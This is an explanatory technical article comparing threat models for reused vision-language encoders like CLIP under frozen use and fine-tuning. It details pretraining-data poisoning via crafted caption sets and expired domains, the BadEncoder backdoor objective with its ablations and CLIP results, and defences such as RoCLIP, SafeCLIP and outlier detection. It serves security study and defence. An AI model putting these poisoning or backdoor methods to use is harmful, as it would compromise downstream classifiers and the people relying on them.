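# Threat models for third-party pretrained vision-language encoders: frozen use and full fine-tuning compared

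## Pretrained encoders, the ways to adapt them, and who might attack

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers, its embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so a developer who wants to sort photographs into categories can often train a small classifier on the embeddings instead of training a large network from scratch. A vision-language encoder adds a second network for text, trained together with the first so that an image and a matching caption get similar embeddings. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

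Most people who build on CLIP download its weights from a public hub, usually Hugging Face, and either use them unchanged or train them further. Nobody can check millions of weights by eye, so the downstream user (the person or organisation building the system) has to largely trust them. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, controls and knows. For encoders, the threats depend heavily on whether the user freezes the weights or retrains them, a choice users mostly make for reasons of cost and accuracy.

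### CLIP's training objective

Older image classifiers predicted labels from a fixed list. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used captions instead. They trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs to match each image in a batch with its caption. The real batches held tens of thousands of pairs. The table illustrates the task with three, using made-up cosine similarities between each image and each caption. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

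| | "a dog on a lawn" | "a red bus" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Write $s_{ik}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $k$, and $N$ for the number of pairs. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

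The first fraction compares one image with all the captions (a row), and the second compares one caption with all the images (a column). The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these fractions. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that training adjusts it along with everything else. With $\tau = 0.1$, the first fraction for the dog photo is $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^1)$, or about 0.79, and its negative logarithm is 0.24. Every row and column in this table has the same numbers, so the whole loss is also 0.24. If all nine similarities were equal, each fraction would be one third and the loss would be 1.10. Training changes both encoders to raise the three diagonal entries relative to the other six.

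This formula contains no term for whether a caption is true, so whoever supplies a pair, including an attacker, decides what counts as a match. It also contains no list of classes, which makes CLIP very reusable and means that an attacker who tampers with the encoder has to manipulate the embeddings before any classifier exists.

### Zero-shot use, frozen use and fine-tuning

A classifier built on an encoder has the form

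$$h(x) = \mathrm{head}(f(x))$$

where $x$ is the image, $f$ the encoder and the head a small classifier that turns the embedding into a class. Users differ in which part they train.

| Kind of use | Encoder weights | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | All unchanged | No training; text embeddings of the class names do its work |
| Frozen use with a linear head | All unchanged | One layer of weights, trained on the user's labelled images |
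| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small added or selected set changes; the rest stay fixed | Usually trained as well |
| Full fine-tuning | All change | Trained as well |

Zero-shot use needs no labelled images. The user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog"), and the classifier picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues describe the result as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Zero-shot use therefore depends on the text encoder, whereas a user who trains a head on image embeddings does not need it.

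Frozen use takes little compute. A linear head that sorts 512-number embeddings into ten classes has 5,130 weights, while the image encoder in CLIP's B/32 version, one of the smaller ones, has about 90 million. The user can run each training image through the encoder once, store the embeddings and train the head on an ordinary computer. Full fine-tuning has to compute and hold gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) for the whole network. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Transfer Learning* that users with limited memory can often train only the last few layers.

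The amount of labelled data matters too. Across the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, a linear head typically needed about five labelled images per class to match zero-shot CLIP, though the number varied widely between tasks. With plenty of labels, the head does better than zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class test, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%. For some tasks, class names are a poor guide and some training is hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists counting objects and telling apart closely related categories among the model's weaknesses.

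The benefit of full fine-tuning is mostly accuracy. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work had found it better than a linear head on most image datasets, but they used linear heads for their own comparisons because fine-tuning can hide what an encoder failed to learn in pretraining. A linear head can't hide these gaps because it can only reweight the features the encoder provides, including any flaws.

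Parameter-efficient fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into either category. LoRA, the best-known method, adds small trainable matrices to some of the encoder's layers and leaves the downloaded weights unchanged. Those weights may match the original file exactly, but the added matrices still change $f(x)$. Security results for frozen use or full fine-tuning do not automatically carry over to LoRA.

### Which encoders people reuse, and how

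OpenAI's original CLIP models are more than five years old, and people still download them in very large numbers. In a community article published by Hugging Face (2025), Loïck Bourdois examined the 50 most downloaded organisations and individuals on the hub, which together account for 80% of all downloads. CLIP was the most downloaded vision model, and CLIP and its derivatives made up 6.4% of the group's downloads, or over two billion. The figures for 2026 look similar. OpenAI's page for the B/32 version showed 23.7 million downloads in the month before late July. An April listing by Hugging Face gave 28.8 million for the larger L/14 version, 2.4 million for FashionCLIP, a version for fashion items, and about 400,000 for a bigger CLIP model from the non-profit LAION.

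Habit and software that loads CLIP by default probably explain much of this lead. Quality does not explain it, because other encoders score higher in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which attaches encoders to language models and tests the combinations on questions about images. Versions of SigLIP 2, from a family of encoders that uses a different form of contrastive loss, take the top six places, while OpenAI's L/14 comes 25th with one language model and 36th with another. The leaders' larger image inputs account for some of that gap, but at an equal 224 pixels a SigLIP 2 model still averages 53.1 to CLIP's 49.8.

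Download counts are only a rough guide. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, as Hugging Face (2026) notes in its spring report on open-source AI, and the counts don't show how anyone used the files. OpenAI's model card puts every deployed use of CLIP out of scope, commercial or not, but it is hard to believe that all of the tens of millions of monthly downloads are for uses within scope.

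How people adapt these encoders is much less clear. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorts Hugging Face downloads by how developers derived each model from an earlier one. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 21% and continued pretraining for 16%. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning accounts for 5% among models modified a second time. These shares cover every type of model, including language models. They also leave out most frozen use, because a company that trains a private head on an unmodified encoder publishes no derived model to count.

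The evidence for frozen use is more indirect. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) state in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* that developers typically deploy CLIP frozen, inside image search systems and larger multimodal models, but they give no count. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) is a current example from a security task. It trains linear heads on CLIP, SigLIP and several image-only encoders to detect printed photos or masks held up to a face-recognition camera. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) covers reuse in general and found 381 distinct pretrained models, including 136 vision models and 51 multimodal models, in 401 open-source projects. Frozen use and full fine-tuning are both clearly common, but the ratio between them is unknown.

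### Four attackers

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three people who could plant something in an encoder before the user receives it: a dishonest provider, a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it, and someone who slips harmful examples into the pretraining data. An outsider who has tampered with nothing, and merely downloads the same public weights as the user, makes a fourth. (Attackers can also poison the user's own labelled data, alone or together with the encoder. That is a separate route.)

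| Attacker | Controls | User's task | User's data | User's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest provider | Pretraining data, loss, final weights | Has to guess a likely class | Unknown | Unknown |
| Republisher | Final weights, starting from a clean encoder | Has to guess, though a specialised encoder narrows it down | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pretraining-data poisoner | A small share of the image-caption pairs | Has to guess a likely concept | Unknown | Unknown, as is the rest of the pretraining |
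| Outsider | Only the images sent to the finished system | Often visible from what the system does | Unknown | Unknown, though queries may give hints |

The provider is the most powerful of the four because they control every choice in making the encoder, but they know little about the customer. Someone who uploads an encoder to a public hub does not know who will download it, so they target a concept that is likely to appear in somebody's task, such as a type of road sign. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the user will train or which defences the user will apply. This seems reasonable for a public hub, but it probably understates what a firm knows when it supplies an encoder to a known client under contract. Zhang and colleagues also consider a supplier who delivers both the model and the training data.

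A republisher has the same control over the final weights but needs far less computing power, because it alters a finished encoder instead of training one. Radford and colleagues' largest vision transformer (a transformer is the network design behind most current encoders) took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. The BadEncoder attack avoids that work by planting hidden behaviour in an encoder that someone else has already trained. It is unclear whether anyone would download the altered copy. Hugging Face reports that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, which favours the official versions. But the same report, drawing on *Economies of Open Intelligence*, says that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and describes many of them as people who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Hardly any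 of this is likely to be malicious, but users are clearly used to getting models from intermediaries.

Someone who can only add pretraining data is in a weaker position. OpenAI collected much of CLIP's data by crawling the web, so getting image-text pairs into a future dataset may take no more than putting them online. After that, the attacker has no control over the loss or the final weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy define an adversary who poisons a very small fraction of the data and has no access to the deployed model afterwards, but their experiments assume more control than that. They add triggers to 10% of the training images, fine-tune CLIP's B/16 encoder on them and then freeze it. Their results are better evidence about a republisher, who could easily do this, than about a stranger with a few web pages, who could not.

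The outsider looks for inputs that the encoder handles badly, without changing the encoder itself. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) shows how much public weights help with this. Its largest search uses at least 31 public encoders to build image alterations that also work on CLIP models outside the set, so the attacker need not know which encoder the victim runs. Under frozen use, the outsider has an exact copy of $f$ and lacks only the head. After full fine-tuning, the outsider has only the weights that training started from, and experiments have to measure how much these still help.

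### Goals and measures

An attacker may want a targeted error, meaning one particular wrong answer. The usual tool is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when the image contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner. The class the attacker chooses for those images is the target class. In CLIP, the backdoor moves the embedding of any image with the trigger towards the text embedding of the target concept, while images without the trigger get ordinary embeddings. An outsider can attempt a targeted error without a backdoor by using an adversarial example, an input altered slightly until an untampered model gets it wrong.

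Causing general errors is a looser goal, since any wrong answer will do. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a content-moderation filter to stop working. An attacker who steals training data instead wants to recover the images on which the user trained. The classifier may still work well while it leaks them, so the user can't tell from error rates whether the theft has happened.

Researchers mainly report two numbers for backdoors. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the classifier gets right, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Zhang and colleagues require a successful attack to keep both above a threshold. Clean accuracy must stay high because a user who sees poor accuracy will discard the backdoored encoder.

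A weakness of ASR is that it counts some images that would have received the target class anyway. The flip rate, a stricter measure, is the share of all triggered images that the classifier put in another class before the trigger and in the target class after it.

Suppose a test set has 100 images and the target class is "bus". The classifier recognises all 15 images that really show a bus, mistakes five others for buses, and makes seven further errors, so its clean accuracy is 88%. After the trigger is added to all 100 images, it labels 65 as "bus", including the 20 it labelled that way before. The ASR is 65%, but only 45 images changed to the target class, so the flip rate is 45%. Zhang and colleagues exclude images that really belong to the target class from their ASR, which would give 50 out of 85, or 59%. This removes the true buses but still counts the five images the classifier had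 already mistaken for buses.

A patch with no effect would have an ASR of 20% and a flip rate of zero on these images. ASR can therefore make a backdoor look stronger than it is when the classifier already misclassifies many images as the target class. This matters when one classifier is much weaker than another, as a linear head may be compared to a fully fine-tuned network on a hard task.

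## Poisoned pretraining data

An attacker who can only add pretraining data relies on an honest provider to unknowingly collect falsely matched image-text pairs from the web and train the encoder, which then learns the false matches. How serious the threat is depends on how many of these pairs the attacker needs and whether they can get that many into the dataset.

### How the attack works

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first study of poisoning attacks on models like CLIP. It describes backdoors and targeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one particular image.

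Both start with a target label, such as "basketball". The attacker collects a varied set of captions $C$ that mention it, either by searching the training data for the word or by filling in the 80 caption templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification ("a photo of a basketball"). For targeted poisoning, they pair one image $x'$, say a photo of a dog, with every caption in the set:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

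For a backdoor, they use many different images $x_i$ and overlay the same small patch $b$ on each of them:

$$P = \{(x_i \oplus b,\ c) : c \in C\}$$

The provider then trains on its own data together with $P$.

The captions have to vary because CLIP has two encoders. In an ordinary classifier the label is fixed, so a mislabelled photo can only change how the network handles images. CLIP's training can raise the similarity of a false pair by moving the image embedding towards the caption's or the caption embedding towards the image's, and only the first helps an attacker whose victims classify images. With just one caption, nothing favours moving the image embedding. With a hundred, Carlini and Terzis argue, moving the one image is simpler than moving every caption. On each pass through the data, the loss pulls the dog photo towards basketball captions a hundred times, in roughly the same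 direction, and pulls each caption towards the photo once. Captions copied from the training data are also paired with correct images, which help keep their embeddings in place. In the backdoor version, the images have little in common except the patch, so the image encoder learns to treat the patch as a sign of basketball.

Poisoning can also change the text encoder. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) poisons CLIP during fine-tuning and finds that image embeddings change more than text embeddings. But the attack still has an effect when the image encoder is frozen and only the text encoder is trained, and is even more likely to put images of the target class at the very top of search results. Poison in the text encoder can affect zero-shot use, but not a head trained on image embeddings.

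### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch, using a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, as the image encoder. They trained on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a similar collection. To test targeted poisoning, they picked random images and random ImageNet target classes, trained 32 models, and counted how often the models classified the chosen image as the target class.

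With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in zero-shot use. With 15 poisoned pairs among the 15 million in YFCC, it succeeded 20% of the time. An untampered model would rarely assign a random image to one particular class out of 1,000, so almost none of these successes are due to chance.

Backdoor attacks need more poisoned examples. With 300 patched images in Conceptual Captions (0.01% of the data), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot use. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so the experiment used 32 models for each of three poisoning rates. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy, so a provider checking only clean accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Earlier attacks that kept the labels looking correct needed to poison about 1% of an ordinary classifier's training data.

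The number of poisoned images an attacker needs may be better expressed as a count than as a percentage of the dataset. To study scale with less compute, Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the embeddings of triggered images are to each other. Two random clean images had a typical similarity of 0.1, while two triggered images had 0.78 in a model with 0.01% poisoning. By this measure, 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. Seventy-five worked in datasets of up to a million pairs but had a weaker effect in larger ones. Larger encoders were easier to backdoor. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, while those with 30 million always did.

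*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on up to 20 times more clean data. Further training on clean data weakened the attack somewhat. The result makes it more plausible that a fixed number of poisoned samples would work on CLIP, but doesn't establish it, because these are text models trained with a different loss.

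### Why a backdoor can miss a linear head

Carlini and Terzis also froze their poisoned encoders and trained linear heads on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. With targeted poisoning, the linear head misclassified the chosen image exactly when the zero-shot classifier did. Backdoor triggers, however, sometimes worked in zero-shot use but failed with a linear head on the same encoder. They did not explain this difference, and it still seems to lack a tested explanation.

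One plausible reason is that the zero-shot classifier sets its class boundaries by comparing images with captions, while a linear head learns them from the user's clean images. Training on the poisoned pairs moved the embeddings of images with the trigger towards the target caption, which the zero-shot classifier uses, but none of the user's images contains the trigger. The table shows how this could happen, using made-up embeddings of three numbers. The caption for "dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and the caption for "bus", the target class, has (0, 0.6, 0.8).

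| Image | Embedding | Similarity to "dog" / "bus" caption | Linear head's score for dog / bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Clean bus | (0, 1, 0) | 0 / 0.6 | 0 / 1 |
| Dog with trigger | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 / 0.64 | 0.6 / 0 |

The third number is zero for every clean image, so the head doesn't learn to use it during training. The trigger mainly changes that number, so the zero-shot classifier outputs "bus" while the head outputs "dog".

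Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and nobody has shown that this happens in them. It is consistent, though, with *CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on repairing poisoned models, which plots embeddings in which triggered images cluster together, far from their clean versions. Poison in the text encoder, which the head never uses, could also contribute. Neither idea explains why targeted poisoning carries over to the head so reliably.

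Frozen use with a linear head may therefore offer some protection against this particular backdoor, but a user shouldn't count on it. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) reports a poisoning attack on image-text training that is more effective than Carlini and Terzis's, especially when few pretraining pairs concern the target class. The attack is easier still for someone who can edit the weights directly. *BadEncoder* (2021) reports high success on CLIP both through trained heads and in zero-shot use. Carlini and Terzis did not test full fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show how it compares with frozen use.

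### Getting the pairs into a dataset

All of this assumes that the provider's dataset includes the attacker's pairs. The attacker can post them online and hope that a crawler collects them, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dependable method. Most large image-text datasets are lists of links and captions, because storing and redistributing the images would be expensive and legally awkward. Everyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, often years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker who buys one can serve different images at the old addresses.

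At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images in a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

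The buyer of a domain can't edit the captions, which stay in the published list, but can pick links whose captions already mention the target label. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target classes, they replaced 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated image, and they trained a CLIP model with a B/32 encoder on the result. In zero-shot use, the model assigned six of the ten unrelated images to their target classes. They also attacked the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares CLIP embeddings with a list of unsafe concepts, and nine of ten harmless images triggered it.

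This experiment is much closer in scale to real pretraining than one with 3 million pairs, but it is a single training run with ten images per goal, and it covers only targeted poisoning. Its thousand poisoned images make up 0.00025% of the dataset. That proportion is similar to three in 3 million, but the number of images is far larger, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a fixed number is enough regardless of dataset size. Carlini and colleagues also found no one using the method. They searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains with new owners and altered images, and the only match whose owner had really changed belonged to a reseller who served advertisements.

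A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one byte of a file changes, blocks this attack. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of every image, and the downloader discards any file that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But the check also discards images that a website has merely resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer accuracy to this protection. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainer indexed them.

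Attackers can poison the text instead of the images, as *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) does during pretraining without any visual trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), however, Huang, Erfani and colleagues consider poisoned images generally more practical for web-scale datasets. Attackers can supply such images through expired domains.

### Defences during pretraining

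A provider can also train in a way that weakens false pairs. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of random captions. In some passes through the data, RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own caption. This usually pairs a clean dog photo with another dog caption. It will probably do the same for a dog photo with a false basketball caption, which breaks the link the attacker wanted.

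On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, again with a ResNet-50, RoCLIP cut the success of targeted poisoning from 15 of 16 images to two, and that of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. Linear heads became more accurate on nearly all of the ten test datasets, mostly because RoCLIP also randomly crops and recolours the images and rewords the captions. Zero-shot accuracy fell on seven of the ten datasets, including from 9.6% to 6.6% on ImageNet, although Yang and colleagues call it similar to CLIP's.

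*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), by the same three researchers, followed with SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP first trains the two encoders separately, so that dog photos group with dog photos and basketball captions with basketball captions, and the image and caption of a false pair move apart. It then links images to text with one pass of CLIP's normal loss at a low learning rate. After that, it puts the pairs whose image and caption agree closely into a "safe" set and applies CLIP's loss only to them. It trains on the remaining images and captions separately, and it enlarges the safe set as training goes on.

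The table gives the results on the full 3 million pairs. Its accuracy columns show the average change, in percentage points, across ten datasets compared with normal training.

| Training method | Targeted poisoning success | Patch backdoor success | Zero-shot accuracy | Linear-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal CLIP | 93.75% | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| RoCLIP | 0% | 0% | −9.7 | −8.3 |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 0% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

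RoCLIP performs worse here than in its own paper. One reason may be that it trained for half as many passes as the others, following its authors' advice that longer training makes the model vulnerable to the poison again. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) reports that SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky set when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. But that is far more poison than an attacker needs, and the safe set is meant to start small. In a longer run on a million pairs, it had grown to 80% of the data by the end.

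The small training set is a bigger worry. The undefended model in this comparison gets 19.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against about 76% for OpenAI's best CLIP. The results on 3 million pairs are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a provider would lose by using the defense on several hundred million.

Removing the poison before training is the alternative. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have unusually sparse surroundings in the embedding space, which a standard outlier score can pick up:

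$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of an image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. If $d_k$ is 0.6 for $q$ and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2, and $q$ is probably an outlier. Triggered images can form tight clusters and still score as outliers if there are so few of them that their $k$ nearest neighbours include points outside the cluster. Huang and colleagues report that they can clean all of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

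### What the downstream user can find out

Users cannot apply most of these protections themselves. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training pairs, so nobody outside the company can search them for poison or check how carefully it filtered them.

If an encoder was trained on a public list such as LAION-400M, a user can read the captions and see which links the provider may have used, but can't be sure the links still lead to the training images. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed between its release in 2021 and August 2022. They saw nothing malicious in the domains they sampled, but a user who downloads the images today will get a different dataset from the one the encoder was trained on. Matching hashes would help only if the provider also checked them and recorded which images it used.

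The newer detectors don't solve this. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), like Huang and colleagues, assumes the defender has the training set. It also measures how many clean pairs the defender must discard to catch every poisoned one, a trade-off that only a provider can weigh.

An encoder can also contain a backdoor when the provider is honest and there is no attacker. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions data, and it was already present in a popular model released by OpenCLIP, the open-source version of CLIP. They could trace it because the dataset is public. A user who has only the weights can't do this and has to trust the provider's account of how it cleaned the data.

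## Backdoors written into the weights, and why a frozen encoder passes them on

Unlike someone who can only poison pretraining data, a dishonest provider or republisher can adjust the finished weights directly until images with the trigger get the embeddings the attacker wants. *BadEncoder* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) showed how to do this with a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images and a single picture of the target class. A user who trains a classification head on the altered encoder gets a backdoored classifier, even though the user's data is clean and the attacker never interferes with the training.

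### What the attack optimises

The picture of the target class, called the reference input, can be an ordinary photo from the web, for example of a truck. The unlabelled images form the shadow dataset, which the attacker uses as a substitute because they don't have the images that users will later feed to the encoder.

The attack starts with a copy of the clean encoder $f$ and trains it into a backdoored version $f'$. Write $r$ for the reference input, $b$ for the trigger, $D$ for the shadow dataset and $\cos$ for cosine similarity. With one trigger and one reference input, the loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

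$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\cos\big(f'(x \oplus b),\ f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\cos\big(f'(r),\ f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\cos\big(f'(x),\ f(x)\big)$$

$L_0$ creates the backdoor. This loss gets smaller as the embeddings of images with the trigger move closer to that of the reference input. With $L_0$ alone, training could move all of these embeddings into a region that a head assigns to some other class. $L_1$ prevents this by keeping the reference input's embedding close to where the clean encoder put it. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, so that a head trained on $f'$ is about as accurate as one trained on $f$.

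*BadEncoder* removed the attack's three terms one at a time to test whether all of them are needed. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, pretrained without labels or captions on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10. It stayed frozen while a head with two hidden layers was trained to classify STL10, a set of photos in ten classes such as trucks, cats and ships. The target class was "truck", and the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner.

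| Term removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ (triggered images) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ (reference input) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ (ordinary images) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

With a clean encoder, the same kind of head had a clean accuracy of 76.14% and classified 10.38% of the triggered images as trucks, about the share of real trucks in the test set. The trigger is therefore useless to the attacker without $L_0$, but the attack still works on more than half of the images without $L_1$.

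The last row is more surprising because $L_2$ is meant to preserve accuracy, yet the ASR collapses without it. The paper attributes this to the head becoming so inaccurate that it misclassifies the reference input. The two remaining terms, $L_0$ and $L_1$, do nothing to keep the embeddings of ordinary images in place. An encoder that gave every image the reference input's embedding would satisfy both terms perfectly and be useless. This encoder didn't go that far, since the head still classified half of the clean images correctly.

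A republisher may not have the provider's pretraining data, so it matters how similar the shadow dataset has to be to that data. The ASR on STL10 was 99.55% with a shadow dataset of 10,000 CIFAR10 images and 98.15% with 10,000 photos of food. The same change lowered the ASR more on other tasks, from 98.19% to 93.27% on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and from 98.30% to 84.80% on SVHN (digits from photos of house numbers).

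One encoder can also carry several backdoors. With a separate trigger for each of the three tasks, a single encoder reached 93.35% on the traffic signs and 100% on the other two. This partly makes up for not knowing who will download the encoder, because the attacker can prepare for several likely users at once.

### Why the head inherits the backdoor

A head receives only an image's embedding, so any head will give two images with the same embedding the same class, however it was trained. Images with close embeddings will usually get the same class too, and for a linear head one can calculate how close is close enough.

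Scale all embeddings to length 1. Let $u$ be the embedding of the reference input, $v$ that of an image with the trigger, and $c$ their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is just $u \cdot v$. Then

$$\|u - v\|^2 = u \cdot u + v \cdot v - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2c$$

so the two embeddings lie $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart.

A linear head gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot z + a_k$ for an embedding $z$, where $w_k$ is a vector of weights and $a_k$ a constant. The gap between the target class $t$ and a rival class $k$ is

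$$g_k(z) = (w_t - w_k)\cdot z + a_t - a_k$$

and the head chooses the target class if this gap is positive for every rival. When $z$ moves from $u$ to $v$, the constants cancel and the gap changes by $(w_t - w_k)\cdot(v - u)$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$|g_k(v) - g_k(u)| \le \|w_t - w_k\|\,\sqrt{2-2c}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ is 0.98. The distance is then $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 0.2. If the difference between the two weight vectors has length 10, the gap can change by at most 2. So if the reference image's class beats the rival class by 3 on the reference image, it still wins by at least 1 on the triggered image. The triggered image gets the reference image's class only if that class also beats every other rival.

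The gap moves by the full 2 only in the worst case, when the shift from $u$ to $v$ points in exactly the wrong direction, so a triggered image may still be classified as the target class at a much lower similarity. But cosine similarity ignores length, which matters because some heads use raw embeddings. If the triggered embedding is a fifth shorter than a reference embedding of length 1, the distance at the same $c$ is 0.27, and the gap could move by 2.7.

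The user's training data matters here only through the weights it produces, and the argument holds even if no one has tampered with those weights. It does require the finished classifier to contain the attacker's encoder unchanged, which freezing guarantees. Full fine-tuning can move $u$ and $v$ apart, so BadEncoder can lose its effect when the user retrains the encoder.

The argument also helps explain why backdoors from poisoned pretraining data sometimes fail against a linear head. In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, the trigger moved the dog photo to (0.6, 0, 0.8), where there are no clean images and the head has learned nothing. BadEncoder would move it close to (0, 1, 0), the embedding of a clean bus, which the head has learned to call a bus. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, found that poisoning gives little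 control over embeddings. They backdoored CLIP's B/16 and B/32 encoders with Carlini and Terzis's method and with BadCLIP, a later attack, then compared the embeddings of triggered images with that of one chosen target image. The largest increase in average cosine similarity was from 0.232 to 0.265.

Comparison with an older technique, the Latent Backdoor Attack, shows the value of working on the embeddings directly. The older attack puts the backdoor into a complete classifier, relies on models derived from that classifier to inherit it, and needs many labelled images from the user's task. *BadEncoder* adapted it to self-supervised encoders and reported an ASR of at most 24.16% on the three tasks, compared with at least 98.73% for its own attack.

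### Results on CLIP

The attack on OpenAI's CLIP used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 as its shadow dataset. These images are far fewer than CLIP's 400 million training pairs and much lower in resolution. The attack changed only the image encoder. The baseline in the table is the share of triggered images that a classifier built on the clean encoder puts in the target class.

| Task and target class | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Baseline | ASR |
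|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen use, head with two hidden layers** | | | | |
| GTSRB, priority sign | 82.36% | 82.14% | 5.37% | 99.33% |
| STL10, truck | 97.09% | 96.69% | 10.00% | 99.81% |
| SVHN, digit one | 70.60% | 70.27% | 20.79% | 99.99% |
| **Zero-shot use** | | | | |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| STL10, truck | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| SVHN, digit zero | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

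Most of the baselines are low enough that the backdoor is clearly responsible. The exception is the last row, where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the digits is barely better than guessing. The clean model already labelled more than half of the triggered images "zero", so the backdoor can account for at most 46 of the 100 points. Clean accuracy falls by less than 0.6 points, if at all, except in zero-shot use on STL10, where it falls by 1.8. A user with no clean encoder for comparison would be unlikely to notice even that drop.

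The attack works in zero-shot use even though the text encoder is unchanged. $L_1$ keeps the reference input's embedding close to the original, which already matches the caption for its class. Triggered images are embedded near the reference input, so they match that caption too.

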